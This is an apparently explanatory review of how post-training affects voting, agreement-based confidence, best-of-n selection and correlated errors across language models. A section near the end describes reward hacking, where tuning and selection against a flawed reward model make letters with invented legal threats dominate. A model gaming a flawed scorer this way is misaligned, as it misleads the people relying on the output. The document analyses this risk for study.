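Suppose two of eight samples give the correct answer to the duck-egg problem, $18. If four of the six wrong samples say $26 and the other two each give a different number, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4, and $26 wins the vote by four to two. If all six wrong answers are different, C is 0 and $18 wins with two votes. The index ignores correct answers, so it measures the variety that affects a vote, unlike the distances in the table above.

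With reasoning on, the collision index was higher on all five sets of problems and at both model sizes, ten comparisons out of ten. The median increase was 0.133. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, along with the share of problems on which at most three of its eight samples were correct:

| Problems | Collision index, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
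|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

On the maths problems, the models also gave far fewer distinct answers when they reasoned. The smaller model's count on MATH-500 fell from 522 to 339. On the multiple-choice questions, the models used every option with or without reasoning, but more of their errors fell on the same wrong option when they reasoned.

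Problem difficulty might explain this result. A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the remaining errors are on harder problems, where it might tend to repeat the same mistake with or without reasoning. On MATH-500, the smaller model made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the index was higher with reasoning in the other nine, with a median increase of 0.124. Most of these nine differences are too uncertain to be convincing alone, so the evidence rests on all of them being in the same direction.

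Voting should help less if wrong answers coincide more often, but on average it captured at least as much of the headroom (the gap between single-answer accuracy and 100 per cent) with reasoning as without. On MATH-500, eight votes raised the smaller Qwen3 model from 84.4 to 89.4 per cent without reasoning, and from 94.8 to 96.4 per cent with it. The gain was smaller with reasoning, at 1.6 points against 5.0, but it was a similar share of the headroom, 31 per cent against 32. Across all eight set-ups (the two Qwen3 models in both modes and the four others), voting captured an average of 25.0 per cent of the headroom with reasoning and 24.9 per cent without. On the other four sets of problems, the set-ups with reasoning captured more, 16 per cent against 9.

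Althoubi attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel out. Reasoning makes errors coincide, which hurts the vote on problems the model mostly gets wrong. But it also makes such problems rarer. Their share fell from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent, averaged over both sizes and all five sets. On the remaining problems, most samples are correct, so the vote nearly always succeeds however the errors are distributed.

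A more direct test uses only problems where one to three of the eight samples were correct. Voting still gave the right answer on 9.8 per cent of these problems with reasoning and 14.4 per cent without. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such problems for the reasoning models to rule out chance. The harm to voting on hard problems is therefore plausible but unproven.

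Even if that harm is real, the model performs better with reasoning. On MATH-500, a single reasoning answer from the smaller model was more accurate than a vote of eight answers without reasoning (94.8 against 89.4 per cent). It also used fewer tokens, about 5,250 compared with 9,600 for all eight.

Althoubi's experiment isolates the effect of reasoning before answering. It doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning, because the two modes share the same parameters, and so the same tuning, and Althoubi tested no base model. Reasoning at the time of answering could also explain some of the difference in how errors are distributed between the Olmo 3 base and Think models, since the Think model reasons at length and the base model was not trained to do so.

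When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed Think's reasoning, their measure of contradiction rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on MATH-Algebra. They interpret this as a sign that the model was producing more varied wrong answers, which agrees with Althoubi's result. The answers stayed as close in meaning as before, but this is compatible with more varied wrong answers because two solutions can have nearly the same text and end in different numbers.

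The raw gain from voting tends to shrink as models improve, but this is weak evidence that tuning has damaged voting, because much of the shrinkage comes from lost headroom. The Think model's low share on GSM8K suggests that something else can contribute, probably errors that the model repeats every time. Testing whether preference tuning causes such errors would require computing the collision index before and after that stage, which the Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow.

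### Is the vote itself less accurate?

On the accuracy of the vote itself, the Olmo 3 results differ by task:

| Task | Base, one answer | Base, vote of 16 | Think, one answer | Think, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.0% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Geometry (MATH-Geometry) | 20.5% | 24.6% | 51% | 55.3% |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
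| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 16.4% | 36.0% | 15.8% | 29.4% |

On maths, the tuned model wins easily. On geometry, voting even adds the same 4 points to both models.

On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every Olmo 3 model, as expected when the misconception is the most likely answer. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss of variety amplifies such errors. The results give this little support, since the base model already favoured the misconceptions and voting lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for Think and only 0.1 for Instruct.

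The CRUXEval results most strongly support the view that tuning harms voting. The base and Think models were about equally accurate with one answer, but with voting the base model scored 6.6 points higher, or 33 more questions out of 500. The final Instruct model did worse still, scoring 18.0 per cent with one answer and 21.0 per cent with voting.

But lost variety doesn't explain this result well. With its reasoning suppressed, Think scored 27.7 per cent with one answer and 44.2 per cent with a vote, beating the base model on both. Yet its answers were even more alike in this mode, with an average distance in meaning of 0.071, compared with 0.090 for normal Think and 0.239 for the base model. Think solves 93 per cent of school maths problems, so it is odd that it does worse on this task when it reasons. Perhaps it often stated its final answer in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

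These comparisons cover all of post-training. To see what preference tuning did, we can compare the votes just before and just after DPO:

| Task and route | One answer, before → after DPO | Vote, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Instruct | 73 → 77% | 84.4 → 86.4% |
| GSM8K, Think | 92 → 85% | 93.4 → 89.4% |
| TruthfulQA, Instruct | 9.4 → 8.2% | 7.2 → 6.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Think | 9.7 → 7.0% | 7.0 → 6.6% |
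| CRUXEval, Instruct | 32.4 → 32.9% | 43.5 → 40.0% |
| CRUXEval, Think | 19.2 → 17.4% | 28.2 → 26.5% |

The vote became less accurate in five of the six rows. In four of those five, single answers also became less accurate, so the model had got worse at the task. In the fifth, CRUXEval in the Instruct route, single answers held steady, as the lost-variety view predicts. The vote's drop there is about 17 questions out of 500 and could be chance. The next stage, RLVR, brought voting accuracy on GSM8K to 87.6 per cent for Instruct and back to 93.4 per cent for Think.

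*When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two small tuned models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing at least 64 samples per question. A majority vote of 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy over all the questions, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

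Both results can hold because the losses are smaller than the gains. Suppose a model answers each of three questions correctly 20 per cent of the time, and its most common answer to each is wrong. It answers a fourth correctly 30 per cent of the time, and its most common answer is right. With a very large number of votes, accuracy falls to zero on the first three questions and rises to 100 per cent on the fourth. Voting lowers accuracy on three of the four questions but raises the average from 22.5 to 25 per cent. In the actual data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

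Voting therefore still makes sense for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, though the improvement may not justify 64 times the computation. The Llama model scored barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Both models had already been tuned, so the paper gives no evidence on whether their base models would have done better or worse.

These results give no good reason to prefer a base model for voting on problems like these. Tuned models usually produce the more accurate vote because their single answers are much better. Preference tuning may lower the vote's accuracy by a few points on some tasks, but the evidence for this is weak.

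### Agreement as a sign of correctness

People also use voting to decide when to trust an answer. If 14 of 16 samples agree, they may assume the answer is probably right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by drawing 50 samples per question and comparing the leading answer's share of the samples with how often it was correct. A model is well calibrated if leading answers with 70 per cent of the samples are right about 70 per cent of the time.

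Nearly all the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered briefly, without written reasoning. The researchers explain this by the way base models learn. If the answers to which a model gives 70 per cent probability are right only 60 per cent of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, and training is likely to find such an easy improvement. SFT trains models in the same way, so it should have a similar effect. Preference tuning and RLVR use different objectives, which give no such reason to expect calibration.

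A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B fits this explanation. The version tuned with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. Tuned models in general tended to be overconfident, so their most common answers had a larger share of the samples than their accuracy justified. This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning harms one use of voting, which is to judge how likely an answer is to be correct from its share of the samples, though the stage-by-stage comparison covers only one family of models.

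Base models lose their good calibration when they reason step by step through maths problems, which is how people usually use voting. On GSM8K, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. This helps explain why voting improves accuracy so much there, since a single sample often misses the correct answer.

Agreement between samples is no guide to correctness if the samples agree on every question. Liu (*The Alignment Tax*, 2026) drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from a tuned model and grouped them by how many word pairs they shared. For 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so agreement could not separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions. In the Mistral family that Nakkiran and colleagues also studied, the share of such questions was 0.0 per cent for the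 base model, 1.5 after SFT and 4.0 after DPO. Liu blames DPO, but its effect in this family is small. The rest of the training recipe evidently matters a great deal, since the share was only 0.5 per cent for a Tülu 3 model also trained with DPO, but 28.5 per cent for a tuned Qwen3 model whose base version had 1.0.

High agreement can mislead even in much stronger models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those majority answers were wrong. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. According to Althoubi's summary of the study, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 per cent.

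*When Self-Consistency Backfires* found something similar in its two small models. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6 per cent, slightly lower than when fewer than half of the samples agreed.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers would arise simply because models give some wrong answers to each question more often than others. They estimated these tendencies from some batches of samples, simulated independent votes, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in a held-back batch. For five openly available models, the simulation reproduced practically all of this agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 per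 cent on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples were Ding's, which many people had collected separately, so differences between their set-ups may account for the rest.

Agreement is still useful for ranking answers. In Althoubi's experiment, outside MATH-500, a correct answer had more agreement than a wrong one about 80 to 83 per cent of the time with reasoning on, and 87 to 89 per cent with it off (random guessing would give 50). A user can therefore check the answers with the least agreement first. But a tuned model's agreement rate shouldn't be read as the probability that an answer is right. On hard questions, answers with 90 per cent agreement can be right only about half the time.

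## Does tuning use up the gains of best-of-n selection?

The gain from best-of-n selection depends on how the winner is chosen. If a program can check whether an answer is right, as a set of tests can for code, the success rate is pass@k. A reward model can reject a good answer or choose a bad one, and tuning towards that same reward model changes what is left to select.

### How a better model can fall behind

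Suppose a base model solves an easy question in 60 per cent of its attempts and a hard one in 5 per cent. Tuning raises the easy question to 95 per cent and lowers the hard one to 0.5. With a perfect checker, the average success rate over the two questions is:

| Attempts | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 51.0% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 53.9% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 63.7% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99.7% |

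The tuned model leads with one or two attempts but trails from the third. By then the base model has usually solved the easy question too, so extra attempts matter only for the hard one. With a thousand attempts, the tuned model catches up. A lower pass@k therefore means that correct answers to some questions have become rarer, but the model may still be able to produce them.

### The evidence from RLVR

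The best-known evidence for such crossovers concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not preference tuning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on maths, code and visual problems, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RLVR models led at one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

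They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and followed it through training:

| Training steps | 821 new problems, 1 sample | 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

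After RLVR, accuracy on the new problems nearly tripled, but pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23, and its RLVR version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. Less random output doesn't fully explain the loss, because the RLVR model still fell behind when they raised its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's.

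Their figures are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. After 150 training steps, the score on new problems had fallen by less than a point, and the MATH500 score had risen slightly. When they compared six training algorithms at 256 samples, three of the resulting models slightly beat the base model on the new problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. The clear losses came with longer training.

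Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that further training on a problem the model already sometimes solves can't raise its pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts). Developers typically draw eight samples per training problem. If one is correct, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can still concentrate the model's output on fewer answers and make correct answers to other problems rarer. In their runs, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above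 the base model's.

Another objection is that a base model may reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model led its base model at every number of samples up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the hardest school maths questions that their models solved, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the RLVR model's 25. When a checker looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess is as useful as correct reasoning, so this dispute is more about reasoning ability than about best-of-n.

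### Which problems RLVR loses

An overall fall in pass@k can hide gains on particular problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared tuned models with their starting models problem by problem, mostly using thousands of samples for each. The 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model gained 48 problems that its starting model never solved and lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would move some rarely solved problems in and out of the count, but about equally in both directions. The imbalance was much smaller in larger models, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 problems and lost 23.

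Yang (2026) asks how many published crossovers could be due to chance in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. The estimates for 100 and 101 samples come from almost the same data, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires clear evidence of both a lead at small sample counts and a deficit at large ones. Of nine public RLVR models run with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one passed, by a narrow margin, and none passed after a correction for testing nine models.

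A low token limit can hide the point at which a base model overtakes its tuned version as samples increase, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit before finishing 30.6 per cent of its answers, against 12.2 per cent for its RLVR version. That pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens but a statistically clear one at 32,000. On 1,060 new problems with the higher limit, two tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models somewhere between about 10 and 60 samples, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

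Yang also found that RLVR raised success on most hard problems. One starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RLVR, it solved one 105 times and the other never. The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of previously solved problems on which the model had settled on a single wrong answer, often the one it had already favoured. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to these problems, the model usually failed to finish it correctly.

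This is not what the formula for the ideal result of training predicts. If p is the chance of a correct answer and every correct answer earns a reward of 1, perfect training with penalty β changes p to

p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)),

which is higher than p for any question the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. At the optimum, then, RLVR can't lower pass@k on any question. The losses must come from the way real training falls short of that optimum, for instance because improving the answers to one problem damages those to another. Preference tuning offers no such guarantee even in theory, since a well-written wrong answer can earn more than a clumsy right one.

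RLVR sometimes extends what a model can do. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model trained with RLVR solved some mazes that its base model never solved in 512 attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions that need two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 of 100 before reinforcement learning and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one, a difference small enough to be chance. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths, but after SFT it raised only pass@1.

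SFT often does better than RLVR at large numbers of samples, even though SFT was the stage that made the Olmo 3 models' answers most alike. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data by both methods. On Minerva, the RLVR model led with one sample, 40.8 per cent to 36.0, but the SFT model led with 256, 66.9 per cent to 55.2. In Yang's controlled runs, four RLVR models fell behind their base model at about 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096, while an SFT model stayed ahead throughout. Zhai and colleagues found the reverse on their two-search questions, where SFT reduced the number solved from 77 to 73. More similar solutions can evidently still cover more problems, so a fall in measured variety predicts pass@k poorly.

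### Before and after preference tuning

The Olmo 3 results of Karouzos and colleagues include a direct before-and-after test of DPO with a reliable checker. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one and with sixteen samples, leaving out GSM8K, where sixteen samples solve about 95 per cent for every model:

| Task | Instruct, 1 sample | Instruct, 16 samples | Think, 1 sample | Think, 16 samples |
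|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Algebra | 56.2 → 51.4 | 83.2 → 81.6 | 76.4 → 74.6 | 78.8 → 78.2 |
| MATH-Geometry | 26.5 → 23.0 | 61.0 → 54.9 | 50 → 50 | 59.5 → 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 → 8.2 | 24.0 → 20.8 | 9.7 → 7.0 | 21.5 → 13.8 |
| HumanEval | 63.4 → 73.3 | 96.3 → 97.0 | 86.7 → 86.5 | 95.7 → 95.1 |
| MBPP | 32.3 → 32.9 | 54.8 → 53.6 | 41.0 → 40.6 | 53.6 → 52.8 |
| IFEval | 78.7 → 78.7 | 90.6 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 74.9 | 90.9 → 86.7 |
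| CRUXEval | 32.4 → 32.9 | 73.6 → 84.5 | 19.2 → 17.4 | 74.5 → 65.1 |

Pass@16 fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons, typically by about a point. In nine of those 11, accuracy with one sample also fell, so the model had got worse at the task. DPO maintained or improved single-sample accuracy while lowering pass@16 only on MBPP and IFEval in the Instruct route, by about six problems each. This is weak evidence that DPO uses up the gains of selection, but 16 samples may be too few to show the effect, since many of the RLVR crossovers appeared only with more samples.

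Best-of-n selection usually works better with a fully post-trained model than with its base model. With sixteen samples, the base model solves 14 per cent of HumanEval's programming problems, while the fully post-trained models solve over 95 per cent. The clear exception is TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The base model gives a correct answer at least once for 28.5 per cent of its questions, compared with 19 to 20 per cent for the post-trained models. Tuning seems to have removed correct minority answers to these questions that a checker could have found.

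HumanEval also shows a reversal between the two finished models, with Think ahead on one sample (87.7 per cent to 81.2) and Instruct ahead on sixteen (98.2 to 95.7). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's extra samples mostly repeating the same solution. But Instruct's lead at sixteen samples is only four problems out of 164, and the measures of variety conflict. Think's programs differ more in meaning (0.117 against 0.093), while Instruct's correct programs differ more in structure (0.59 against 0.53). Both models went through DPO, so the reversal can't show what DPO did.

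### When one correct answer isn't enough

Pass@k treats all correct answers as equal, but a user may want to choose among them, for example to find the cheapest of several workable plans. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two linked points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The paper's main measure is the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions.

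After RLVR, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter model. The model had solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after one kind of RLVR it did so for as few as 22. Ideally, RLVR would preserve the relative odds of different correct solutions, but in practice the solutions that come up more often earn more rewards and become even more likely.

Leading models are already very narrow in this sense. All 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 128 colouring problems were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. One sample was therefore enough to get a valid colouring, and the other seven would add almost nothing for someone choosing among colourings. Developers train such models in many ways, so this result doesn't show which kind of training is responsible.

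### Selection as a form of tuning

Preference tuning and best-of-n selection with a learned scorer both shift the answers a user receives towards those the scorer rates highly. Tuning does this by changing the model, while best-of-n discards lower-rated drafts. Lambert points out that the two can be compared by their KL divergence from the original model.

For best-of-n, this distance has a simple formula. Let u be the share of possible letters to the landlord that score lower than a given letter. For a single draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n drafts, its density is n u^(n−1), so if no two letters tie, the divergence is

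∫ n u^(n−1) log[n u^(n−1)] du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.20 for eight drafts and 3.17 for 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains that it is only an upper bound when letters can tie or repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true distance levels off as n grows. If a model writes only two different letters, equally often, best-of-eight moves it by 0.67. No number of drafts can move it by more than log 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most return the better letter every time.

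In the earlier example, the letters' scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best of eight averaged 7.4. Developers could train the model to write a letter as good as the best of eight on its first attempt, as *BOND* (2024) aims to do. If this worked perfectly, the best of eight drafts from the new model would match the best of 64 from the old one, which averages 8.3. Selection would then add 0.9 instead of 1.4, because training had already used part of the gain.

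Tuning can leave the gain from selection unchanged. Ideal RLHF multiplies each letter's probability by exp(r/β), and with β at 1 this moves the bell curve up by one point without narrowing it, so best-of-eight still adds 1.4. The gain does shrink when scores approach a ceiling. If scores start out spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same training raises the average from 5 to 9 and the best of eight from 8.9 to 9.9, so selection adds 0.9 instead of 3.9. In both examples, the selected letter scores higher after tuning. This is true in general at the RLHF optimum, because the multiplication raises the chance that a letter exceeds any given score, and therefore the chance that at least one of n letters does.

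In practice, training seems to capture only part of the gains from selection. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that on reasoning tasks, the gains from training a model with a reward model were much smaller than those from best-of-n selection. Selection could therefore still help after tuning, but measuring how much would require taking the best of n from the same model before and after RLHF or DPO, with people judging the winners. Such a test is harder to find than one that uses a reliable checker, which Olmo 3 provides.

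### When the scorer is wrong

A higher score is useful only if the reward model measures quality accurately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that selecting the top-scoring answer from a flawed reward model can make reward hacking worse. Reward hacking means earning high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. Optimising a flawed score too strongly is called over-optimisation.

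Suppose 1 per cent of the untuned model's letters contain an invented legal threat. The reward model gives these letters 10, but they deserve 2. It scores all other letters correctly, with the same bell curve as before. Now tune the model perfectly towards this scorer with β at 1. The sound letters improve by a point, but the share with invented threats rises from 1 to 25 per cent, because their high score multiplies their probability by much more. The quality of the letter that best-of-n selects is then:

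| Drafts | Untuned: invented threat selected | Average true quality | Tuned: invented threat selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.0 | 25% | 5.8 |
| 8 | 8% | 7.0 | 90% | 2.6 |
| 64 | 47% | 5.3 | nearly 100% | 2.0 |

For the untuned model, selecting from a few drafts improves the quality of the answer, but selecting from many lowers it. For the tuned model, selecting from eight drafts already gives a much worse answer than taking one. Tuning and selection both make the same flaw more common, so using the same scorer for both is riskier than using it for only one. The size of the effect depends entirely on the invented numbers, but the effect can arise whenever a scorer gives its highest scores to a rare kind of bad answer.

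Developers can reduce this risk by combining several reward models. If three scorers have different weaknesses, a letter that exploits one of them might get 10, 2 and 2, an average of 4.7, and lose to an ordinary sound letter. Taking the lowest of the three scores is stricter. But combining scorers, like combining forecasts, doesn't remove errors they share. If all three learned the same weakness, perhaps because they trained on the same human judgements, the letter gets 10 from each and still wins.

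## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models make many of the same mistakes, though their errors overlap less than those of repeated samples from one model. Asking several models can therefore help when all of one model's samples share an error, but not as much as people hope, because the models' errors aren't independent.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. They set aside the other questions because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Their data covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes many commercial models. Their regressions imply these rates of agreement:

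| Two models, both wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong option at random | 13% | 33% |
| Average accuracy, different developers | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same developer | 46% | 62% |
| Average accuracy, same base architecture | 47% | no data |
| Accuracy one standard deviation above average, different developers | 45% | 74% |

On HELM, how often models make the same mistakes depends far more on their accuracy than on who built them. On Hugging Face, where many entries are modified versions of a few popular models, a shared architecture matters more. In a third data set, 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the gaps between their scores and human scores correlated between models at about 0.65.

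Random picking is a weak baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that 70 per cent of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20 per cent another and 10 per cent the third. Two models that both miss the question will then agree 54 per cent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), even if their errors are independent. Tempting options could therefore explain much of the 60 per cent agreement on HELM, though shared errors harm a vote whatever their cause. They could also explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy, if the questions that strong models still miss are mostly those with one very plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

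### Fifteen models estimate quantities

Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 openly available models 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities, without answer options. They collected 2.51 million answers. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12 to 34 per cent of the questions, and wrong by a factor of more than 100 on 30 to 63 per cent.

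Samples from one model shared most of their error (a median of 90.6 per cent of the variance), so teams of thirty samples had only slightly less error than a single answer. The median reduction was 1.7 per cent and the largest was 5.4 per cent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent if the samples had scattered around the true value instead of a wrong one.

Combining answers from different models worked somewhat better than combining answers from one model. The errors of single answers from two different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty answers from thirty such models would be worth 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10 for thirty answers from one model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined the five models closest in accuracy, the error was 6.6 per cent lower than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. The mixed team's advantage over a team using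 only the best of the five was small enough to be due to chance.

They also scored all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models. About 4 per cent did better than their best member, but none significantly beat a team of only gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model and the most accurate of the fifteen. Among five-model mixtures, the team's error followed the average accuracy of its members almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly depended on how correlated their errors were (−0.10). These models differed widely in accuracy, so correlated errors could still matter more in other mixtures.

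The models also shared errors that mixing couldn't cancel. All fifteen overestimated on average, so a mixed team was no less biased on average than its members. All fifteen also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at roughly two million. This pattern explained a median of only 17 per cent of the shared error, so most of that error was specific to particular questions.

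Discussion between copies of a model didn't help much. When five copies saw one another's answers and revised their own over two further rounds, their disagreement fell by 93 per cent, but their shared error hardly changed. Copies that revised without seeing the others' answers improved at least as much.

These models had at most 72 billion parameters and didn't use extended reasoning, but large overlaps also appear in other studies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors in three commercial models' forecasts of events had an average correlation of 0.77.

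### Better than the average member, rarely better than the best

On the 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent, so the paper concludes that voting doesn't help. But the fifteen models averaged 74.6 per cent, and the vote beat eleven of them. Voting therefore gains almost ten points on average over picking a model at random, though it is worse than using the best model if you already know which one that is.

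At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but random guessing would produce nearly the same figure. Each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^15). The paper's inference that the group collectively "knows" the answers therefore does not follow from this result.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method that returns one of the models' answers, including a vote, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, where β is the share that every model gets wrong. The correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and no two of them have correlated errors. If their errors are fully independent, β is 12.5 per cent, but it could also be zero or 25 per cent.

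On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of Chen's fifteen models scored 92.3 per cent, and at least one of the fifteen was right on 96.7 per cent of the questions. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model should answer each question, but none reliably did better than using the best model for every question.

Liu reports much better results in *LLMs as a Jury*. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each answered the problem once without seeing those solutions, and Liu kept the Qwen3 solution whose answer most of them also reached. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this gave 17 correct answers, compared with 11 for a majority vote among Qwen3's own solutions. Seventeen was the maximum possible, because Qwen3 had found the right answer to only 17 of the problems.

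Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The correlation across problems averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. But the other models were also better at some of these problems. A vote among twelve of DeepSeek's own solutions got 19 of the 30 right. The table compares votes within each of these two models with a vote of all four models, each answering once:

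| Problems | Qwen3 alone | DeepSeek alone | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 65.4% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 28.8% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |

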